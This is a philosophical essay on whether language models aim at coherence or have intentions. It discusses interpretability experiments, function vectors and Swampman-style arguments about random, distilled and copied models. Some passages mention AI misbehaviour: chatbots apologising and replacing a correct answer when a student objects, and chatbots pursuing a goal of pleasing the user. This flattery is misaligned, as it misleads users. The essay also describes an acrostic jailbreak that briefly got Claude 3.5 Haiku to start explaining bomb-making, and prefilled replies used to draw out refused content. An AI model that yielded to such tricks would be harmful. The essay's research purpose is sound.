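Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case in which coherence conflicted with another disposition. A user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a harmless-looking phrase, then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model spelled out the word and started to answer. It refused only after finishing the sentence it was writing, in a new sentence beginning with "However". The researchers found that features promoting correct grammar and self-consistency had influenced the words between the start of the answer and the refusal.

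In this case, the model had a reason to stop, but the pull toward a well-formed sentence kept it going for a while. This suggests that parts of the network have the function of keeping sentences well formed. It is weaker evidence of regulation, because the sentence was already well formed and the features were not responding to an error. It also does not count against the imitation account, because writers nearly always finish their sentences, so finishing this one was probably also the most likely continuation.

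### Words put in a model's mouth

The model that had "Rowboat" inserted into its answer took the blame for the word. Models in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* usually did better. The researchers showed a Claude model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but they wrote its answer themselves, using a random word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it typically replied that the word was an accident.

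The model could have detected in two ways that the forced word, "bread", was not its own. It could have reread the sentence and judged "bread" an unlikely thing for it to say, or it could have drawn on its earlier activations, which already contained a forecast of its answer. To find out which, the researchers added a pattern for "bread" to the activations before the forced word, leaving the text unchanged. The model then accepted the word as its own more often.

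The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another model judged whether each reply disowned the word. Adding the pattern later, while the model was reading the question about its answer, didn't have a similar effect. This control helps rule out the possibility that the pattern simply made bread seem a natural subject. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other models showed it more weakly.

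This experiment comes closest to showing regulation. One internal state represented what the model was going to say, and the model's judgment of the text depended on whether the text matched that state. But the researchers asked the model about the mismatch, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have corrected it without being asked. The mismatch was also just an unexpected word, "bread", rather than a contradiction.

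Training might also explain why a model checks whether words are its own. People sometimes write the beginning of a model's reply, hoping it will go on to say something it would otherwise refuse to say. Developers train models to resist this, and that training may have rewarded noticing words that were out of character. The check would then help with coherence only incidentally.

When a model accepted the planted word, it also invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example it asserted the reason confidently, and in another it recognised that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. This looks a little like Velleman's drive to make sense of one's own conduct, but Velleman's drive has to affect what the agent does next, and these explanations came after the behaviour they explained. They also show that a model can give a coherent but false account of itself.

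Other experiments in the same work tested what models can notice about their internal states. When researchers added a concept at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 control trials with nothing added, most of the models, including all the commercial ones, never claimed to detect anything. The researchers call the ability highly unreliable. They also say they did not directly demonstrate that a model represents its own states rather than merely having them. A model with Velleman's aim would need such a representation.

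Models can also represent a concept without writing about it. When the researchers told a model to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, its activations represented aquariums more strongly than when they told it not to. In some models, including Opus 4 and 4.1, this representation faded by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the words the model wrote. A plan to avoid a certain drug for a patient might persist in the same way between the turns that mention it.

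### States a model can put into words

According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain has a "global workspace", a small set of contents that a person can report, reason about deliberately and use flexibly, while most processing is automatic. In July 2026, Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have developed something that works similarly.

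MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes how the researchers measured each activation pattern's average effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts, to identify the concepts the model is ready to put into words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), an outside commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache place these patterns in a band of intermediate layers.

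If a model represented coherence as a target it could report and reason about, the workspace would be a natural place to find it. But the model might not need the workspace to write coherently. Goltsev (2026) reports in *The Model's Inner Stage* that removing the workspace states ended the model's flexible reasoning but left automatic tasks such as fluent writing intact. This is a second-hand summary on a company's blog, so it is weaker evidence than the research itself. Fluent text can also become incoherent after three paragraphs, so intact fluency doesn't show that the model can stay coherent without the workspace.

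If the result holds for coherence within a sentence or two, that coherence is like a reader stumbling over something that doesn't fit, which doesn't require representing a target. Remembering a patient's enzyme deficiency throughout a long conversation might still require the workspace. Researchers could test this by removing the states, having the model write long answers, and separately counting contradictions between neighbouring sentences and between distant paragraphs.

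The method finds patterns by their effect on the output, so their influence on what the model writes is expected. That influence also doesn't show why training kept them. Training might have kept them because they improve predictions, or because flexible reasoning earns rewards on long tasks.

### Does a planned rhyme amount to an intention?

Williams has examined whether any of these internal states are intentions. In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he explains five features that philosophers associate with intentions. He draws especially on the philosopher Michael Bratman for the last two in this table. The right-hand column gives Williams's assessment of the states he examined.

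| Feature of intentions | Example in people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| They direct action and don't just describe the world | Intending to put beer in the fridge, as opposed to believing that it is there | Some evidence, with complications |
| They can be about the near or distant future | Clicking one's fingers now, or retiring in one's sixties | Fairly strong evidence, but it is unclear how far ahead they reach |
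| They can be specific or abstract | A precise dance step, or getting a well-paid job | Fairly strong evidence, but it is unclear how abstract they get |
| They commit the person | Choosing to eat the cake, having also wanted to lose weight | The weakest match |
| They shape further plans | Deciding on a holiday, then buying tickets | Fairly strong evidence, mainly from the rhymes |

His two candidates are the planned rhyme and the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). If a prompt gives a model the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then the word "up", it will usually answer "down". The researchers extracted a pattern from the model's activations during such tasks. When they added it while the model processed the word "common" without any examples, the model answered "rare". The pattern seems to stand for the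 task of finding opposites, much as an intention stands for something to be done. To some extent, the researchers could also add such patterns together to produce a new combined task.

The model's planning of rhymes seems to lack the commitment that an intention involves. A person who intends to spend her holiday in Denmark doesn't at the same time intend to spend it in Thailand. But at the end of the first line, features for "habit" and "grab it" were active along with "rabbit", and all of them seemed to influence the words that followed. Because the software picks words partly at random, the model might end the couplet with "rabbit" only seven times in ten. Williams thinks the networks make some outcomes more likely without determining which one occurs, and that this may be a fundamental feature of how they work.

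The text may supply some of the missing commitment. Once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", it almost has to write "rabbit", because it can't go back. But this commitment comes only from words already written, so it wouldn't keep a model to a plan that those words had not yet made hard to abandon. It therefore falls short of an intention.

Williams is also unsure whether these patterns direct anything. They can be active while a model is still reading a prompt, when they produce no text and may only describe the task. And if a pattern's function depends on its history, whether these patterns have the function of steering may differ from model to model. A model doesn't write anything during next-token training, so the patterns' power to steer its writing may be a side effect of their usefulness for prediction. But training on text that the model writes itself could have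 selected them for steering.

Iwan Williams concludes that models have states that are "intention-like" in many, perhaps surprising, respects but differ from human intentions in important ways, according to the abstract on his PhilPeople page. He doesn't think the question of whether models have intentions needs a yes or no answer. A later paper listed on the same page, about whether AI models can be artists, goes a little further. In it, he and five co-authors suggest that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have required of artists may arise in some models.

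Even if a model fully intended to end on "rabbit", that would not be an intention to write coherently. For that, it would need a state that represented coherence whatever the subject, and some of the patterns researchers have found are less general than they seemed. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated in direction, so the pattern for "find the opposite" depended heavily on the format of the question. They also found more stable patterns, which they call concept vectors. A state for coherence would similarly have to stay much the same whether the contradiction was about a train, a drug or a character's name.

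### Turning the state up and down

If researchers found a state that favoured consistent text, they would still need to know whether it was there for the sake of coherence. The intervention test in Williams's paper on structural correspondence can be adapted to find out. It separates the question of whether the network's later processing responds to a state from the question of whether the network's success depends on it.

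Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provided the kind of evidence needed for the first question. They extracted the pattern that takes a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it when the model was about to name another country. When that country was China, the model produced "Beijing" instead, though the addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The second question is harder because, for Williams, what counts as success depends on how the network was trained, so researchers have to score a pretrained network on its predictions.

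We can illustrate the test for coherence with the invented transcripts in which most speakers are careful about the time of their train and a few are muddled. Suppose a pretrained network has learned to match both kinds of speaker, and strengthening the state adds 1 to the logit of the consistent answer, while weakening it subtracts 1.

| Setting of the state | Chance of a contradiction | Average penalty |
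|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 10.4 per cent | 0.135 |
| As training left it | 6.9 per cent | 0.118 |
| Strengthened | 3.9 per cent | 0.133 |

The network does best at the task it was trained for when the internal state has the strength that training gave it. Strengthening the state further makes the network contradict itself less often but perform worse at that task. We should expect this if the state serves prediction.

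If later training has selected for coherence, it should have moved the state away from the setting that predicts best. If it left the network at the strengthened setting, for example, weakening the state would lower the prediction penalty from 0.133 to 0.118 but raise the chance of a contradiction from 3.9 to 6.9 per cent. Such a network would be giving up some predictive accuracy for consistency, which training for prediction alone would not favour.

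Researchers would need to measure approval separately, which they could do by having raters judge the model's answers at each strength of the state. The test works only on questions where raters tend to prefer a less coherent answer, such as a warm one that contradicts itself. If strengthening the state reduced contradictions but lowered the ratings, and training had left the state at the strength where ratings were highest, the state would seem to serve approval.

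An internal state that served coherence might still not have the setting that produces the fewest contradictions, because a useful model must also do other things. For example, it has to concede when a user is right, even though that contradicts what it said before. Large changes to a state can also damage the network in ways unrelated to the state's purpose, so small changes are more informative.

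Researchers may learn more by weakening a state than by strengthening it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with map coordinates, pushing the model's internal states closer to the correct values helped the model far less than pushing them away hurt it. The researchers suspected that the model was already performing close to its best.

### Reflex, role or regulation

A model could also correct itself by reflex, without keeping track of whether its text makes sense. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss the same difficulty for deception. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it doesn't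 change its approach, it has probably only learned a habit.

One could test for an aim at coherence by varying the text in ways that a reflex would get wrong. A model that had only learned to write "wait" whenever a text gave two different times for one train would write it even when the text explained the delay, and would miss a contradiction that involved no numbers.

Smith and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is really deceiving anyone. Similarly, a model playing a rambling drunk contradicts itself as part of the role, so its contradictions are no evidence that it lacks an aim at coherence. If its internal states registered each contradiction but it corrected none of them, that would suggest it could detect contradictions without being driven to remove them. Researchers could then look for what causes the model to start correcting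 contradictions again when it drops the role.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to establish a model's beliefs, desires or intentions, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in behaviour. The unstable function vectors give this some support. But behaviour alone can't distinguish a careful writer from a good enough imitation of one.

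It seems better to combine behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used both to judge whether a model moving around a simple grid world was pursuing a goal.

The same combination would improve on the planted-error experiments, in which models corrected mistakes in mathematical solutions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards such corrections because they help the model reach the right answer, so an experiment could instead plant a contradiction that doesn't affect the answer. For example, a solution about ticket sales might put the concert in a church in its second line and in the town hall in its ninth.

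A model that aimed only at the right answer would have no reason to fix a contradiction that didn't affect that answer. A model that imitated careful writers might fix it, but should stop if the earlier text were full of careless mistakes. If a model kept fixing such contradictions even in careless text, and stopped when researchers suppressed the internal state that registered them, neither training to predict text nor rewards for correct answers would easily explain its behaviour. Training on human approval still might, because raters may have taught the model to correct careless users' mistakes.

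## Would an identical model without the training history have the aim?

Every experiment on a model's activations would give the same result on a second network with the same weights, no matter how that network came to exist. But if an aim depends on why training kept the weights, one network could have the aim while the other lacks it. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is absurd, mostly by discussing Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a man created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp.

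### Swampman and the random file

In his 1987 essay *Knowing One's Own Mind*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagines lightning striking a dead tree while he is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which he calls Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise his friends, moves into his house and appears to write his articles. Nobody notices a difference, but Davidson thinks that Swampman can't recognise anyone, because it has never met anyone, and that it means nothing by the sound "house", because it did not learn the sound in a setting that would have given it a meaning.

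In the machine version, a faulty computer can take the place of the lightning, because a model's weights are only a long list of numbers. Suppose the computer fills a file with random numbers, and every one happens to equal the corresponding weight of a trained chatbot. If the chatbot has a billion weights stored in 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in a number about 4.8 billion digits long. An engineer who loaded the file into the usual software would have a working chatbot. It would give every word the same probability as the trained one does, so it would contradict itself as often and repair the contradictions in the same way.

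### Why Millikan denies that Swampman thinks

Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, points out that Swampman has neither a past in which it learned things, which is what troubled Davidson, nor an evolutionary past, which troubles her more. Nothing in its head is an adaptation for forming beliefs or for "contradiction elimination", so nothing determines whether it is using its brain correctly. She writes that if its brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. She concludes that Swampman doesn't think, because an activity with no purpose isn't thinking.

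The same reasoning applies to the random file. If training kept a part of the trained chatbot because it helped remove contradictions, then removing them is that part's function. The random file contains the same part, which does the same thing, but the part isn't there because of its effects.

The random chatbot would have no goals on Butlin's instrumental view either, since it has learned nothing. His view also implies that a hand-written chess program has no goals, but that conclusion is harder to accept for the random chatbot, because it does everything that a model with goals does.

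Millikan considers whether she and her opponents disagree only about how to use the word "thinking", as in William James's example of a dispute over whether a man who circles a tree has gone around a squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk. She answers that the human sciences study groups whose members resemble one another for a reason. People are alike because they inherit copies of genes that have undergone natural selection, so a psychologist can learn about people in general by studying a few. Swampman resembles Davidson, but no such process connects it to the rest of humanity.

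This is a good reason not to count Swampman as human, but a weaker reason to deny that Swampman has aims, because things with different origins can be similar in ways that matter to science. Engineers learned about lift from birds, for example, even though aeroplane wings did not evolve. Systems with aims might be a group of this kind, including some that evolved, some that were trained and perhaps a few that arose by accident.

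### A duplicate that goes on learning

Few historical theorists think Swampman could never come to have thoughts. Davidson says in a note that he isn't claiming that an accidental or artificial object could never think. Swampman "simply needs time" to build up a history of dealings with the things it talks about. According to Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea agrees that a new Swampman's internal states would not yet have settled content, but holds that they would acquire it as Swampman learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post on LessWrong, adds that as soon as Swampman looked around, its own brain would start this process by adjusting its thoughts to its surroundings.

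A chatbot differs from Swampman here because its weights stay fixed while people talk to it. The random chatbot could answer questions for years without any weight being kept because of its effects. Within one conversation it could adjust to what the user had said, but the next conversation would begin from the same weights.

Developers could give the random chatbot a history by training it further. Suppose they reward consistent answers and the weights hardly change because they are already good. On Shea's view, the weights that earn the reward would then start to have functions, because what they do would now explain why they stay as they are. Training could, on this view, give a network an aim while changing almost nothing in it. Natural selection has long done much the same for hearts, mostly by eliminating worse ones.

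Someone could also give the file a history by choosing it. If a developer generated random files, tested each one and kept the first that gave consistent answers, that file would be in use because of what it does, like the network that a programmer breeds from varied copies. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests, half seriously, that whoever invents a story about a chance duplicate does the selecting, by picking a coherent one from all those that chance could produce, although nobody within the story picks it.

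### Is the duplicate a counterexample?

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* uses the name "Swampman intuitionists" for philosophers who think that a duplicate formed by chance would have thoughts with content. They think Swampman plainly has such thoughts, and that this refutes the historical theories, which imply that it has none. Davidson cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who called it "absurd" to suppose that people in relevantly similar physical states could differ psychologically, but Davidson warns that Putnam may have meant something narrower by "psychological".

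The same argument about machines would be that if the trained chatbot aims at coherence, an identical one produced at random must too. But the argument is only as strong as the intuition behind it, and that intuition is much firmer about a man than about a file. Swampman is convincing partly because it would presumably feel pain if it burned its hand, and a theory that traces aims to history can accept that it would.

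We can have a similar intuition about functions, where feelings aren't involved. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, one participant brings up "swamp hearts", which have no evolutionary past but still pump. He thinks it would be a mistake to deny that pumping is their function, because that would miss why he cared about functions in the first place.

Dropping history altogether also creates a problem. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* points out that, across the whole of space, gas particles must sometimes drift for a moment into the shape "1+1=2". If a thing has meaning whenever it looks as though some process shaped it to be accurate, this cloud means that 1+1=2. A commenter on the post reasonably suggests requiring one mechanism that produces a state and another that uses it, as a frog's eyes produce signals that its tongue muscles use. The gas has neither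 mechanism, while Swampman has both, as does the random chatbot if later layers use the state that registers contradictions.

The post also reports a reply by Papineau, who compares a theory of this kind with the discovery that water is H₂O. Imagining another liquid that behaves like water doesn't refute that discovery, and Papineau thinks a theory of what thoughts actually are likewise doesn't have to cover Swampman. This seems fair for that case, but developers regularly make models whose behaviour comes from something other than their own rewards, and a theory of aims has to cover those.

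### Distilled models

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce what another model, the teacher, writes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned largely by reinforcement learning to work through problems. It also released smaller models that had learned the skill from about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, with no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek reported that one of these students did better at competition mathematics than a model of the same size that the company had trained by reinforcement learning.

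A student of this kind resembles Butlin's mimic, which in his view has no goal because its learning did not respond to results. But DeepSeek kept only correct solutions among the reasoning examples, so a different standard of correctness would have given its students different examples. What the students learned therefore depended on the results of the teacher's attempts, though not on the results of their own.

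Distillation also selects for matching the teacher, even when that makes the student less coherent. Suppose the teacher contradicts itself in 5 per cent of its answers and the student in only 2 per cent. If we treat each answer as a choice between a consistent ending and a contradictory one, the slope of the distillation loss with respect to the contradictory ending's logit is 0.02 − 0.05, or −0.03. A training step of size 1 therefore raises that logit by 0.03 and makes the student less coherent. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each consistent answer would instead lower the logit by about 0.02. So the student's parts have the function of matching the teacher, and the student works properly when it contradicts itself in 5 per cent of its answers.

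Developers may want a distilled model to do more than match its teacher. If they distil it to get a cheaper program that gives consistent answers, then giving consistent answers is part of its purpose by design, and a contradiction copied from the teacher is a fault by their standard.

### Copied files

Copying a file of weights, unlike distilling a model, carries over every number from the original. If training had ended with other weights, the copy would have those weights too, and on Millikan's account this dependence is what makes one thing a reproduction of another. The copy therefore inherits whatever functions the original's parts have. A randomly generated file that happened to match the original would have contained the same numbers whatever had happened in training, so it inherits nothing.

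On Butlin's view, a copy should also count the same as the original, because the learning that explains what a model does explains the outputs of every copy equally well. It would be strange if copying removed goals and functions, because companies run a popular chatbot as many copies, and hardly any user would then have talked to a model that had them.

Companies often round the weights of a copied model to save memory, which makes the copy a little less accurate than the original. On Millikan's account, the copy still has the original's functions, just as a mispronounced word still has the functions of that word.

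### Functions without a past

On some accounts, a part's function depends only on what the system is like now. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that the function of a part is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system that we want to explain. To explain how a body supplies its muscles with oxygen, we mention that the heart pumps. Swampman's heart makes the same contribution, so it has the same function.

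By this standard, a part of the random chatbot that registers contradictions has a function, since it helps the chatbot write consistent text. But when the chatbot plays a muddled speaker, the same part helps it contradict itself at a realistic rate. Both are functions, and which one we mention depends on the ability we are asking about. Millikan makes this point in her remark about soup, where she allows that Swampman's organs can work well or badly relative to an observer's interests. Philosophers call these causal-role functions. They are easy to find and help explain how a network works, but we can't use them to show that a network is trying to be coherent rather than lifelike.

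*Rethinking Biological Functions* recommends a narrower account, in which a part's function is its contribution to a goal of the system. This avoids a problem for historical theories, which seem to imply that a new trait that already helps bacteria survive has no function until selection has favoured it for generations. It also excludes the soup, since being eaten isn't one of Swampman's goals. But it can't settle whether a model aims at coherence, because we would first have to know the model's goals.

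The philosopher Rosa Cao explains function in terms of optimisation without appealing to the past. Each possible setting of a network's weights can be pictured as a point in a landscape, where the height of the ground is the score that a network with those weights would get. Training moves a network uphill. Cao suggests that what systems do at the peaks determines the functions of similar systems nearby. The random file has the same weights as the trained model, so it lies on the same peak and would have the same functions, although training never moved it there. A slightly damaged copy would lie a little below the peak, so there is a sense in which it would be working badly.

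This may be the best way to do without history, but the random file lies in many landscapes at once. Its weights could be at a peak if the score is accuracy in predicting both careful and muddled speakers, and halfway up a slope if the score is consistency. An animal's present surroundings help to fix which landscape counts, and the trained model has the landscape its developers trained it in. Nobody has scored the random file on anything, so somebody would have to choose a landscape for it, much as somebody has to choose an ability before looking for causal-role functions.

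### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

Other philosophers explain desire through what a creature would do. Robert Stalnaker holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett hold that a creature has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour. Neither account requires a particular kind of brain.

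Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that existing language agents have desires on both accounts. A language agent is a language model inside a program that keeps files of the agent's observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One inhabitant began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every other resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little else would connect these conversations, so an interpreter needs the goal to explain them.

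They make the same claim about representationalism, on which a desire is an internal state that has content and causes behaviour. The party goal is an English sentence in the agent's memory that affects what the agent does. But the sentence is about a party only because English speakers have used its words in a certain way. A random file that happened to contain the same letters would raise the same problem as the cloud of gas. So an account that mentions only present states may still depend on history for what those states mean.

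By the same argument, a designer could give a language agent a desire for coherence by adding a sentence to its file saying that it wants its accounts of events to be consistent. If the agent then checked its notes and corrected conflicts between them, it would fit Stalnaker's definition as well as the party host does. That desire would belong to the agent as a whole and would disappear if somebody deleted the sentence. We would learn little from it about the language model inside, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say can't form memories or carry out long-term plans by itself. They acknowledge that language agents might not have desires under some theories, such as those that require conscious feeling or a mind organised like a human one.

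On a dispositional account, the aim of a model without such a file depends on how widely the pattern holds. A pretrained network stays in character whether it is continuing a careful author or a muddled one, so its dispositions fit a desire to stay in character better than a desire for coherence. Someone who had seen it continue only careful authors might think it wanted coherence, so these accounts can distinguish having an aim from seeming to have one. But they imply that two systems that would behave alike in every possible situation have the same aims.

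Chatbots' instability is a further difficulty for interpretationists. Goldstein and Levinstein think it may be the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer completely. They see two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or the varying answers might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. A goal of pleasing the user would also explain why a chatbot supports a user's plan one day and the opposite plan the next, which a goal of coherence would not. An interpreter who considered only single answers might attribute a goal of coherence, so the choice between the two goals depends on how much of the chatbot's behaviour the interpretation has to cover.

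Davidson, an interpretationist, denied that Swampman has thoughts, even though Swampman's behaviour is as easy to interpret as Davidson's own. He held that what a *fully informed* interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning is all there is to learn, and such an interpreter would know that lightning created Swampman. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough for having thoughts, from a supplemented version that adds background conditions. Davidson's verdict on Swampman requires something like the supplemented version, with a causal history among the conditions.

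The table shows what each account implies if a trained model got an aim at coherence from rewards for consistent answers.

| Account | Random file | Distilled student | File copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected functions | No function until it learns or somebody selects it | Its parts are for matching the teacher | Same functions as the original |
| Butlin's instrumental view | No goal | No goal, or at most a borderline case if developers filtered the examples by results | Same goal as the original |
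| Causal-role functions | Same functions as the original | Same only if its parts contribute in the same way | Same functions as the original |
| Dispositions and interpretation | Same desires as the original | Same desires if its behaviour matches in new situations too | Same desires as the original |

A student model often matches its teacher well on questions like those in its training examples and less well on unusual ones. Researchers can't test every situation, but knowing how a model learned helps predict what it will do in untested ones. So even someone who thinks that only dispositions matter has a reason to ask about a model's training.

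### What counts as a mistake

Knowing the random file's history doesn't help us predict its output, because we know that its weights are identical to the trained model's and the weights determine the probability of every word. But the weights don't determine which of these words would be mistakes.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application after a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's calculations, with about 150,000 connections, but these don't help. It then explains that SmartCredit learned to match the scores human assessors had given to millions of earlier customers, and that with other training data the same program might have ended up estimating people's political views.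 If the assessors would have given Lucie 700, the network has made an error. A randomly generated file that happened to have the same weights would also produce 550, but nothing about its origin would make that score too low.

We can construct a similar case for coherence. One network learns to predict what people say about their trains, without telling careful speakers from muddled ones, and so gives a contradiction a probability of 6.9 per cent. Another network starts out contradicting itself 20 per cent of the time, and its developers reward it for consistency until they run out of money, by which point the rate has fallen to 6.9 per cent. By coincidence the two networks end up with identical weights, so inspecting the weights could not show which training a network had. Yet when the first network contradicts itself, it is doing what its training favoured, whereas the second is failing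 in a way that more training would have made rarer.

Someone who rejects the appeal to training history could define a mistake as a departure from what a system usually does. If a network contradicted itself 6.9 per cent of the time, every contradiction would then be a mistake, even in the network that learned to produce them at exactly that rate. The definition would also imply that something that never works isn't broken, although a pineal gland that has never secreted melatonin is defective.

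A dispositional theorist could say instead that a mistake happens when something interferes with a disposition. But a chatbot may contradict itself because it is playing a drunk, because a user has pasted in garbled text, or because the conversation has become longer than it can take in. To decide which of these count as interference, we need to know the conditions in which the chatbot is supposed to work. Millikan makes the same point about people, who can misidentify things at a magicians' convention or in front of Disneyland's mechanical rabbits. She argues that there is no principled way to separate proper functioning from breakdown without appealing to the thinker's history.

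The best reply is that some systems mark their own mistakes. If a chatbot contradicts itself and then withdraws one of the statements, it seems to treat the contradiction as an error, and the random chatbot would do the same. This gives a system's present structure a standard of its own, but the correction can also go wrong. When a student objects to a right answer, a chatbot may apologise and replace it with one that conflicts with the rest of its explanation. If training kept the correcting mechanism because it removed contradictions, the mechanism has failed here. A reader can still see that the random chatbot's new answer is worse than the old one, but there is nothing its mechanism was supposed to do instead.
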